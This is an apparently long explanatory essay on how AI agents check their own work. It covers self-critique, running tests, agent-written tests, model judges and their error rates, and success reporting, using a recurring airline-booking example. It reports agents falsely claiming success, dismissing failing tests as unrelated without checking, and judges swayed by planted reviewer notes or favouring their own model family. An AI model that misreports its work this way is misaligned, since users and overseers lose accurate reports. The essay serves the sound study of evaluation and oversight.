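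The fact concerns the number of steps in the best known procedure, which a language model doesn't necessarily follow. Stechly and colleagues argue that if a model mostly retrieves text resembling what it saw in training, how hard the problem is for an algorithm doesn't matter. Their program checked colourings with a single loop, while GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. The argument is less persuasive for later models. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths than on the other problems, though the gains were still small when a model judged its own answers.

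Other problems are almost as hard to check as to solve. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the right answer to a question about it, and Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on tests of scientific and everyday knowledge. They also found that models were generally most accurate at checking the kinds of problem they were best at solving. Self-critique is therefore likely to be least reliable on the problems an agent most often gets wrong.

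Even an easy check can fail if it goes wrong for the same reason as the solution. Suppose the airline's agent handles 80 of 100 requests correctly, and its review accepts 90% of the correct results and catches 80% of the errors. It then accepts 72 correct results and 4 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted results are correct. If half of the errors come from misreading the request, and the agent misreads it the same way in the review, all 10 of those errors pass, along with 2 of the other 10. The share of accepted results that are correct falls to 86%. If every error has a shared cause, the share falls to 78%, slightly worse than the 80% without any review, even though the steps of the check are just as simple.

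Rereading can help an agent find things it has overlooked in its own prompt. The retail agent that left 443 Maple Drive on the second order had both that record and the customer's correction to 445 in its prompt. If it had been told to compare every address with the correction, it might well have caught the error. But if the agent had never opened the second order, it would have had to query the database to find the wrong address, because rereading the conversation couldn't have revealed it.

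## Checking by running tests and inspecting results

In *self-verification*, an agent checks its own work by taking an action, such as running a test or querying the environment state. An agent that never opened the second order, for example, can still find the wrong address by opening it. The result comes from the system itself, so it can contradict what the model has already written. If the airline's update failed silently, a call to `get_reservation_details` would return a Friday flight even though every earlier message mentioned Saturday.

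The agent still chooses where to look and what result to expect, however, so a misread request can mislead this kind of check too.

### After the first complete solution

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a check worked well. The model GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. It filled in the missing steps and compiled the file in Coq, a system that accepts only valid proofs. The compiler rejected line 13, where the model had used an assumption in the wrong direction. The model replaced that step, and the file then compiled without errors. This case is unusually favourable because the compiler supplied both the result and the standard for judging it.

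Measuring how often such checks work requires knowing whether a solution was right when the agent checked it, but official evaluators normally score only the final state. Luo and colleagues tested ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, with three attempts per task. Three language models read the record of each run without seeing its score and marked the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution, right or wrong. They also noted whether the agent then checked the solution and whether the check exposed an error. To score that earlier solution, the researchers repeated the agent's commands up to the marked point on a fresh machine and ran the official evaluator there, which gave a valid verdict in 98% of the replays.

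| Question | Average of ten models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent check its first complete solution? | 99.53% | 98.1–100% |
| If the solution was wrong, did the check expose an error? | 61.43% | 48.9–71.5% |
| If the check exposed an error, was the solution wrong? | 92.65% | 85.5–98.7% |
| If the solution was correct, did it pass? | 90.25% | 86.8–93.1% |
| If the solution passed, was it correct? | 51.52% | 29.8–67.3% |
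| Did the agent repair an error it had detected? | 49.36% | 23.7–75.7% |

The harness's standard prompt contains no instruction to check work, so the models seem to do this by default. Telling them to check more often would therefore add little; they need better checks and repairs.

Even so, the work after the first complete solution raised average accuracy from 31.9% to 57.3%, and every model gained at least 14.6 percentage points. Some of this gain is ordinary debugging, because a program counts as a complete solution even before the agent has run it, just as the proof did before GLM-5.2 had compiled it.

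The table also covers only the first round of checks, so a pass there is not final. GPT-5.5's accuracy, for example, rose from 49.2% to 78.7%. About 19 points of this rise came from errors that it detected in the first round and then repaired (0.508 × 0.496 × 0.755 ≈ 0.19). Most of the other 10 points must have come from errors that it missed in the first round and corrected later.

Stronger models tended to detect a smaller share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 detected 49.6%, compared with 69.8% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Perhaps stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, so most of their errors are ones a quick test won't reveal. But GPT-5.5 repaired about 75% of the errors it detected, while Qwen3.5-9B repaired only 24%.

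Across the ten models, the repair rate correlated with final accuracy at 0.98. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of how much recovery matters, but a model that is good at repairing solutions is probably also good at producing them, which weakens the evidence. The labels also contain some errors. The labelling models agreed with human-reviewed labels on 20 trajectories 77% to 87% of the time, so the second decimal places in the results mean little.

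### What a pass is worth

Only about half of the solutions that passed the checks were correct, although the checks passed 90% of correct solutions and rejected 61% of wrong ones. This is mostly because most first solutions were wrong. Suppose 31 out of 100 are correct, which is close to the measured average. At the measured rates, about 28 of the correct ones pass (31 × 0.9025), and so do about 27 of the 69 wrong ones (69 × 0.3857). Of the 55 solutions that pass, 28 are correct, or about 51%.

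If 80 of the 100 solutions were correct, about 72 correct solutions and 8 wrong ones would pass, so about 90% of the passing solutions would be correct. This calculation is only illustrative because it assumes that the detection rates stay the same when the agent succeeds more often. With GPT-5.5's lower detection rate, about 10 wrong solutions would pass, and the share of passing solutions that are correct would fall to about 88%.

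A correct solution is about 2.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (0.9025 / 0.3857), so a pass multiplies the odds of correctness by about 2.3 in both cases. Odds of 31 to 69 become roughly even, and odds of 4 to 1 become roughly 9 to 1.

A failed check is stronger evidence, since a wrong solution is about six times as likely to fail as a correct one. But its reliability also depends on the share of solutions that are correct. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, about 12 wrong ones and 8 correct ones will fail, so the agent will try to repair 8 solutions that already worked.

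Of all first solutions, 31.9% were correct, compared with 51.5% of those that passed these checks. This is a verifier gain, as Lu and colleagues defined it, of about 20 percentage points. They found almost no gain when Qwen3 and DeepSeek models judged their own answers by rereading them. The tasks and models differ too much for a precise comparison, but the difference fits the idea that running something provides evidence that rereading can't.

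### Checking the wrong thing

A check can run without errors and still fail to test what the task requires. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research paper, its code and a fresh virtual machine, and asked them to get the code running. A hidden evaluator then ran a small version of one of the paper's experiments, such as training a model for one pass through the data. Across 51 tasks, success rates ranged from 7.8% for GPT-5.4-Mini to 51.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

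In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped itself rather than running out of time or steps. Each agent had to write a summary with a status, and 60 of those 102 reported success. Another 32 reported partial success, which is much less of a problem because a user who treated "partial" as "not working" would nearly always have been right. Only one of the 33 self-stopped runs with that status passed the evaluator.

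In 86 of the 102 runs, the agents had done some real checking by trying a target script, a program or a training command from the paper's code. In the other 16, they had done only something superficial, such as importing a library or displaying a help message. Wang and colleagues use the term *self-validation drift* for a real check that departs from what the task requires. The agent may check the wrong target, use a check that is too weak, or leave out a requirement.

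All of these mistakes could happen with the airline request. The agent might open the traveller's other Friday reservation, accept the absence of an error message as proof that the update worked, or confirm the Saturday date without checking the refund.

In one DeployBench run, GPT-5.3-Codex had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model to a new task by training a small number of extra parameters. It installed the AdaLoRA library, built a toy model, confirmed that the library worked on it, and reported success. The evaluator then ran the repository's own training script on 64 examples for three steps. The script crashed immediately because a package needed to load a real language model was missing. The toy model didn't need that package, so the agent's test couldn't have revealed the problem.

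The agents were told to run a "simple smoke test", such as a small demo, and not to run the full experiments, so a toy model arguably qualifies. But they were also told that the user would later run experiments from the same folder, and that the environment should be ready for them. A completion condition that named the paper's training script would have removed the ambiguity. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents work out such a check themselves from the paper and its code, by finding a short run that uses the same main components as the real experiment.

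### Tests that agents write for themselves

Programming projects often come with tests, but these seldom cover features that don't exist yet, so coding agents write their own. It is hard to show that this helps. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the problems and created a new test file for only 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created one for 97.6%.

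Models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions while keeping the model the same. When they told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it began doing so on 93.2% of the problems. It solved 359 problems either way, gaining 27 and losing another 27. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to create test files, Kimi solved 13 fewer problems and used 49% less input text, while DeepSeek solved 9 fewer and used 33% less. None of the differences in problems solved was statistically significant, but the researchers ran each condition only once per problem, and the results are still compatible with a loss of about 6 percentage points.

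This doesn't mean that checking is useless, because an agent without a new test file could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code directly. Many of the test files also weren't strict tests. For each problem it solved using test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote on average about 5 statements that compared a value with an expected one and 20 that printed a value, which helps only if the model recognises that the value is wrong.

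A test that compares values automatically can still be wrong, because somebody must decide what value to expect. Suppose a coding agent writes the airline's `fare_difference` function so that it ignores the sign. If Friday costs $189 and Saturday $250, the function returns 61, and the airline pays the traveller $61 that it should have charged. If the agent bases its test on the code it has just written, the test may well expect 61 and pass. It will then fail when somebody corrects the function.

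Agents sometimes write tests that repeat the faults in the code. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests written after faulty code tended to do this. Their fault-detection rate was 14%, significantly lower than that of tests written independently. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes an experiment with small faults planted in three software projects. Between 8.4% and 16.9% of the generated tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the original, so they would have flagged a correct fix as an error. Very few did the reverse.

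*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the models had inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour.

A test can also miss a fault because it leaves out the component that fails. Programmers often replace a slow or inconvenient component with a *mock*, a stand-in that gives fixed answers. If a test of the airline's software replaces the booking database with a mock that always returns a Saturday flight, the test can pass even when the real database rejects the change. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents are more likely to add mocks, which make tests easier to generate but possibly less effective at checking real interactions.

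Despite these weaknesses, a reader who skims an agent's test file may see little reason to distrust it. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared more than 200,000 files and found that agents and humans wrote strong and weak comparisons in roughly the same proportions, although the agents' tests more often gave different results between runs.

A full set of passing tests can be misleading. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes agents that rebuilt standard utilities from their documentation, without access to the originals. One of these utilities was `make`, which programmers use to build software from source code. The agents' version passed every test they had written, but it could build little beyond a simple C program. Attempts to build real software exposed missing features that took about another week to add and debug.

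### The errors that remain

Newer models haven't solved the problem. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build 73 software features in stages. At each stage, the agent extended its earlier code to meet a new specification, and hidden tests checked the result, with no feedback to the agent. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Passing the agent's own tests was therefore almost no evidence that the code would pass the hidden ones.

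Luo and colleagues found a gain of about 20 points from a pass, compared with about 2 in FeatureArc. The timing may explain much of the difference. They looked at the first check of a first complete solution, when simple errors were still present. The FeatureArc figures describe the agent's last test before it moved on. By then the agent had presumably fixed the errors its tests could detect, leaving those they couldn't. If so, tests that are very useful to the agent while it works can be nearly worthless to a supervisor who sees only the final result.

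Covering more of the specification helped somewhat. Stages in which the agent's checks covered every criterion passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% for those in which they covered only some. But a test can cover the right criterion and check for the wrong result. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, a specification explicitly stated the result that the hidden test required.

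The agents also tended to dismiss failures. In 367 FeatureArc stages, the agent's last test failed, and in 321 of these it said the failure was unrelated or existed before its changes. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code it started with, but it did so in only 23 cases. Some of these claims may have been right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test still passed the hidden tests.

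An undetected error also damages later work. In FeatureArc, agents passed the hidden tests for new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% after a failed one. After a failed stage, they usually continued without detecting the earlier error, and when their own tests passed, the work was correct only 24.5% of the time.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found a similar pattern in series of 20 programming requests, each starting from the code left by the previous one. Ten models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of whole series. If each request succeeded independently 95% of the time, about 36% of series would have no failures (0.95^20). The actual figure was 39%. In the other completed series, later work repaired earlier failures. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance that an error would go undetected.

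In one experiment, the agent received a single message after each failed request, stating only that verification had failed, and had one round to repair its work. This raised the share of completed series from 51% to 59%. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message didn't help, so the benefit came from the information rather than the second attempt.

More specific information helped even more. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. But with the repairs, the share of series in which something stopped working at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try a feature before requesting another that depends on it.

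### Training a model to check its work

If models check by habit but check badly, training might help. A common way to train a small model is to have a larger one carry out whole tasks and train the small model to reproduce those runs. But the small model then learns from checks on the larger model's solutions, which contain different mistakes from its own. Luo and colleagues changed this with a method they call Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation:

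1. The small model works on a task until it has a complete solution.
2. A larger model, GLM-5.2, takes over with the same conversation and the same machine. A temporary instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any errors and check again.
3. The official evaluator scores the result, and the researchers discard runs that fail.
4. The researchers remove the temporary instruction and train the small model to reproduce only the larger model's part of the run.

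The training minimises

L(θ) = −E[ Σ log π_θ(a_t | x, h_t) ], with the sum running from t = t_c to the end of the run

Here x is the task, h_t is everything that happened before step t, a_t is the larger model's action, and π_θ is the probability that the small model assigns to that action. The sum starts at the handover, t_c, so the small model's own steps provide context, but training doesn't reward the model for repeating them.

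Luo and colleagues compared this with training on the larger model's whole runs, using the same tasks and about 7,500 examples for each model. They also tested the trained models on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks differ from the training tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Trained on whole runs | Trained on takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
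| Qwen3.5-27B, TerminalBench | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, TerminalBench | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The takeover method raised TerminalBench scores by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points. Training on whole runs helped less there and lowered every score on SWE-bench Verified, in one case by almost 26 points. The takeover method lowered only the smallest model's score on that benchmark, by about 2 points. The trained models wrote more text per turn but took fewer turns, so they used slightly to moderately fewer tokens overall.

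Better checking and repair account for only part of the gain. On average, the accuracy of first solutions rose by 5.5 points, and the improvement from first to final solutions grew by 7.2 points. The rise in first-solution accuracy is odd because the models had trained only on what came after those solutions. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check may also influence earlier decisions.

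A further experiment with Qwen3.5-9B supports starting from the model's own work. It scored 33.3% after learning from takeovers of its own solutions and 29.2% when GLM-5.2 had written the solutions as well. Solutions from two other Qwen models gave scores in between, but those scores varied by several points from run to run, so the order is uncertain.

The method needs a reliable evaluator for thousands of training tasks, because the researchers keep only the runs that pass. An airline that wanted to train its agent this way would first have to write an evaluator for its own bookings, refunds and refusals.

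## Using a second model as the judge

An airline that has no program to evaluate its bookings can have a second model judge the agent's runs. This *evaluator model*, often called a judge, is either a different model from the agent's or a fresh copy of the same one. Setting it up takes little more than a prompt, whereas a program would need rules for every kind of refund and refusal. But the judge is also a language model and makes its own mistakes.

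### What each kind of judge can detect

Whoever sets up a judge has to choose a model and decide what evidence it gets. A judge may only read the transcript of the run, or it may also act on the product by opening the reservation, running the program or clicking through the website. For the airline request, the choices differ roughly as follows:

| Choice | What it can detect | What it will probably miss |
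|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | A slip in a long run, such as a forgotten refund | A misreading that the model would make again |
| Smaller model | An obviously missing result, at low cost | Faults that only a more capable model would notice |
| Model from another family | Some misreadings peculiar to the agent's model | Misreadings that both families share |
| Reading the transcript | A change made before the traveller said yes | An update that failed without an error message |
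| Acting on the product | A reservation that still shows Friday | The missing yes, which leaves no trace in the database |

The airline's judge needs the conversation to see whether the traveller consented, and the database to see what was booked. The evaluator behind Claude Code's `/goal` command is a smaller model that reads the conversation but does not run checks. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the term in its title for judges that run explicit checks, such as inspecting the state of the environment, and base their verdict on the results.

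### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

Anthropic separated the generator from the evaluator because agents that graded their own work confidently praised it, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. The developer who ran the experiments reported in March 2026 that a separate evaluator still tended to grade generously, but that making it sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

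The evaluator used Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would. It also tested the application's server and database. A sprint failed if it scored below the minimum set for any criterion.

At first, the evaluator found real faults but then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The developer read its logs for verdicts he or she disagreed with and changed the prompt accordingly. After several rounds the verdicts seemed reasonable, though the evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

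The request for a retro game maker shows why the judge should click through the application. The single agent's games didn't respond to the keyboard because the code didn't connect the characters properly to the running game. The fault wasn't visible on the screen, so a judge looking only at screenshots could easily have passed the games. The full harness's game worked, although one level had a wall too high to jump.

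This is one developer's case report, not a controlled trial. The harness also included a planner and cost more than 20 times as much, so it is hard to credit the evaluator alone for the result.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator was worth the overhead only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone. The music program, which took about four hours and $124 to build, was hard enough for it to help. The evaluator reported that the program lacked two features the specification required, dragging clips along the timeline and control panels for the instruments. But it could not hear the music, so its feedback on how the program sounded was of limited use.

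### How often judges are wrong

Controlled tests compare a judge's verdicts with those of human experts or an official evaluator. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of successful runs that it rejects. These two rates can differ greatly, and a single accuracy figure does not show the difference.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges against expert labels for 1,302 runs by four web agents. No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs that each one accepted were failures. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, reached 69.8% and recognised 83.1% of the successes. The agents succeeded on only 17% to 33% of their test runs, so a run that this judge accepted was still at least twice as likely to be a success as an average run.

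The judge made some simple mistakes. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent added Cocoa Puffs to the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought them. Another agent had to open the item in the second row and second column. It opened one in the first row and claimed it was the right one, and the judge accepted this.

The benchmarks' own coded checks had the opposite weakness. Their precision was 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of the successes. One check accepted only the name itself, so it rejected a sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park.

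Coded checks can be more accurate than a language-model judge. In *OpenComputer* (2026), checks that read the exact state of an application agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 runs, while a language-model judge agreed on 95. Coded checks are probably the better choice when a program can read the outcome directly, and a judge is probably better when many different answers are acceptable.

A newer model doesn't necessarily make a judge better in both directions. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, tested two existing judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, and their own Universal Verifier on 140 web runs that people had labelled:

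| Judge | Underlying model | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

GPT-5.2 made both older judges much stricter. An airline might accept the extra strictness if a wrong refund costs more than rechecking a correct one, but WebJudge with GPT-5.2 would send back more than half of the correct runs.

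The Universal Verifier writes its criteria from the task alone, before it sees the agent's run, because a model that writes and applies criteria in one step tends to tailor them to what the agent did. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and checks separately for side effects, such as the agent buying a warranty that the user didn't request.

The team developed the verifier on those 140 runs, so a second set of 106 is a fairer test. On that second set, the verifier accepted 8% of failures and rejected 31% of successes. The human labels were also uncertain. After the annotators read the verifier's reasoning, their agreement with it rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63, and nearly all the verdicts they changed went from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues say the annotators had missed those failures, although some may have deferred to the verifier.

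### Tools help, but judges still defer

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much acting on the product helps a judge by having the same models judge 516 runs with and without tools. Judges were scored by F1, which combines precision with the share of successes recognised. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek v3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The benefit varied widely by task, with GPT-5 mini gaining 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than 2 on database tasks.

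Shi and colleagues conclude that judges with tools consistently beat the best models without them, but in their results Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini scored with them. An F1 score in the seventies is also modest, because a judge that accepts every run scores about 67 if half the runs are successes.

Even a judge that finds the right evidence may not act on it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) describe a judge that queried a database, confirmed that all 200 rows had moved, and passed the run. When they added a false note to its prompt saying that a domain expert had already found some requirements unmet, the judge again confirmed that all 200 rows had moved, but failed the run.

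Across four judges and five datasets, notes in the prompt stating that an answer had a fault overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by two Claude judges, the judge had written the right conclusion before overriding it. Telling the judge to check for a fault had far less effect than telling it the fault was there. A harness should therefore keep earlier verdicts out of the judge's prompt, and use a question such as "Is the refund correct?" rather than a statement that a reviewer found it wrong.

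The agent's own claim of success could similarly influence the judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that confident closing messages misled judges of customer-service runs. But *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) randomly varied whether judges of code saw the agent's final message, and found no increase in false acceptance when they did.

### Better agents can be harder to judge

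Li's main experiment used fixes that 35 coding agents had written for 250 SWE-bench Verified problems. Three models judged each fix by reading it and the problem, without running any code. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40.0% of failed fixes and rejected 22.2% of successful ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66% of failed fixes and rejected 10% and 13% of successful ones, respectively.

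The rates behind these medians varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of failed fixes, depending on which agent wrote them. On the same problems, the three judges' false acceptance rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Perhaps a strong agent's wrong fix looks more like a right one, but the data don't establish the cause, and the tests that supplied the labels are also sometimes wrong.

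A judge's verdicts can therefore show progress that the tests don't. After one upgrade, the success rate of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed by −0.4 percentage points on the tests, which is indistinguishable from no change, but rose by 9.6 points in GPT-6 Sol's verdicts. A company relying on those verdicts would have released the new version with unjustified confidence.

### Self-preference and shared mistakes

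*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour outputs from its own model or family. It is easy to overestimate, because a judge that can't solve a hard problem may accept any model's wrong answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures only how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from another model of comparable ability.

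Some studies find that judges clearly favour their own outputs or those of their model family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged complaint handling, and each favoured its own family most, though GPT-5 did so least strongly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour their own outputs. The ratio was 1.88 on programming problems when judges recognised the output as their own. Among the outputs that were most predictable to the judge, it was 1.48 for programming and only 1.03 for health questions.

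Other studies find little or no sign that judges favour agents from their own model family. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a Gemini judge passed GPT agents' runs 3 percentage points more often than the GPT judge did. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that a judge from the agent's family favoured the agent on some measures but not on others. When Li reanalysed AgentRewardBench, a Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often.

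Even models that show no favouritism can make the same mistakes, which are called *correlated errors*. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Hiding which model wrote an answer might reduce self-preference, but it can't help when the judge would have made the same mistake.

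Adding more judges helps less when the models make the same mistakes. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%. If each model had been right 75% of the time and their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

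Suppose the airline uses two judges, each of which accepts 20% of failed runs, and requires both to approve. If their errors are independent, only 4% of failures get through. If the second judge accepts 80% of the failures the first accepts, 16% get through, which is little better than the 20% with one judge.

A judge from another family is a sensible default, because the earlier comparison of 37 models on reasoning problems found larger gains from such judges. But lower accuracy is a serious drawback, even in a more independent judge. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels 97.1% of the time and showed no sign of favouring GPT-5.5, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed 87.7% of the time. A majority vote of those two and GLM-5 agreed 94.6% of the time, less often than GPT-5.4 alone. The airline should choose a judge by testing candidates on its own runs.

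### Testing a judge before relying on it

A practical test needs people's labels and some failures whose cause is known:

1. Write down what counts as success before anyone looks at a run.
2. Collect recent runs from the agent now in use, and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Plant known failures by copying successful runs and introducing one fault into each copy. Keep the originals in the sample.
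4. Run the judge and calculate its false acceptance and false rejection rates separately.
5. Read the disagreements, correct the labels or the judge's prompt, and repeat the test on runs that played no part in the changes.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives a useful example of how to do the labelling. Three experts independently labelled 100 runs from five agent configurations, using the same information as the judge. This tests whether the judge interprets the evidence as experts would. The airline also needs to know what that evidence leaves out, so its labellers should check the booking database even if the judge can't.

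Suppose they label 60 runs as successes and 40 as failures, and the judge accepts 54 of the successes and 10 of the failures. Its false rejection rate is 10% and its false acceptance rate is 25%. But with only 40 failures, the actual false acceptance rate could plausibly be between 14% and 40%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would produce only about ten failures per hundred runs, which is one reason to plant failures deliberately.

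*BabelJudge* (2026) plants faults by swapping one tool for another, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, removing a required argument or corrupting a tool's result. The airline could edit transcripts so that the refund goes to the wrong card, the traveller's confirmation is missing, or a second reservation is changed. If the judge can query the database, the database must contain the fault too. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses runs whose labels are correct by construction, so any flag on a clean run is a false alarm. Planted faults may be easier to notice than natural ones, so the airline should report the results for each separately. It could also add a false note from a "reviewer" to some prompts to see whether the judge changes its verdict.

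Once the airline knows both error rates, it can correct the judge's overall success figure, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends. The standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is

success rate = (share accepted − false acceptance) / (1 − false rejection − false acceptance)

If the judge accepts 77% of next month's runs, the estimate is (0.77 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.25) = 80%.

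The correction assumes the error rates haven't changed. If the airline installs a better agent whose failures are more convincing, the judge might accept 45% of them. The true success rate would then be (0.77 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.45), or about 71%, and the old correction would overstate it by 9 percentage points. In Li's coding experiment, correcting a new version's score with the old version's error rates increased the average error in comparing versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

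The airline therefore needs fresh labels whenever it changes the agent or the judge. Those labels may provide most of the information about how well the agent performs. When Li combined a judge's verdicts with test results for 80 tasks to compare two versions of an agent, the verdicts narrowed the margin of uncertainty by only 5%.

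## Stopping and reporting

Most users never see a judge's verdict. They see that the agent has stopped, and they read its last message. But whether the goal is met, whether the agent has stopped and whether it reports success are separate facts about a run. For the traveller who wants to fly on Saturday, they can combine like this:

| Flight moved and refund paid? | What the agent does | Consequence |
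|---|---|---|
| Yes | Stops and reports success | The traveller can rely on the message |
| Yes | Stops and reports failure | The traveller may buy a second ticket |
| Yes | Keeps working | The airline pays for useless steps, and one of them may undo the change |
| No | Stops and reports failure | The traveller knows to call the airline |
| No | Stops and reports success | False success: the traveller arrives on Saturday without a seat |
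| No | Keeps working | Harmless while the agent makes progress, expensive once it doesn't |

A check that looks only at the final database can't tell the first three rows apart.

### Robots that reach the goal and carry on

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, scored the goal and the report separately, using models that controlled a robot in simulated houses. At each step, the model receives one picture from the robot's camera. It can move, interact with an object in the picture, or end the episode with a report such as "success", "fail" or "open". It gets no signal that an action has worked. Each episode has two scores:

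- W is 1 if the goal holds in the house at the end, and 0 otherwise.
- B is 1 if W is 1 and the episode ended with a report that matches the state of the house.

A robot that switches on the right lamp and then wanders until it runs out of steps gets W = 1 and B = 0.

Over 1,000 episodes, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B met the goal almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. But Doubao also reported correctly in 37.1% of episodes, and InternVL in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL met the goal, it ran out of steps without reporting. It mostly kept moving around the house after meeting the goal. Slow recognition doesn't seem to be the problem, because when models did report correctly, they took only one or two steps on average to do so.

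Other models often reported success falsely, GPT-5.4 in 54.0% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.9%. Among the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the robot had neither moved closer to its target nor changed any relevant object.

The difference between W and B doesn't reveal this kind of failure, so the rate of false reports has to be measured as well. Claude Sonnet 4 had a difference of only 4.1 percentage points, compared with 22.5 for InternVL, but it met the goal in just 25.2% of episodes and so had few successes to misreport.

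Chen and colleagues also tried giving the models two signals after each action, one for an object that was out of reach and one for a blocked path. Neither signal showed whether the goal was met. With these signals, Gemini 3.1 Pro met the goal 13.9 points more often, and its correct reports rose almost as much. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its episodes without any report rose by 8.5 points and its correct reports rose by only 0.9.

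An airline's agent has an easier job because its tools return text describing the booking, but agents with such tools still misreport their progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents on τ²-bench's telecom tasks end every message to the customer with a tag for the stage they had reached, then compared the tags with the state of the system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right tag 87% to 89% of the time after completing a task, but only 6% to 12% of the time midway through. Most of their wrong tags midway through named a stage before the first change.

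GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem. After the researchers removed formatting that their software couldn't read, all 726 of its mid-task tags were right, but only 48.1% of those after completion. The wrong tags all named an earlier stage. Most of them came before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved, so the model may have been waiting for that confirmation. Waiting is arguably good service, but a harness that relied on the tag would have kept the agent working on a finished task.

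### Stopping too early

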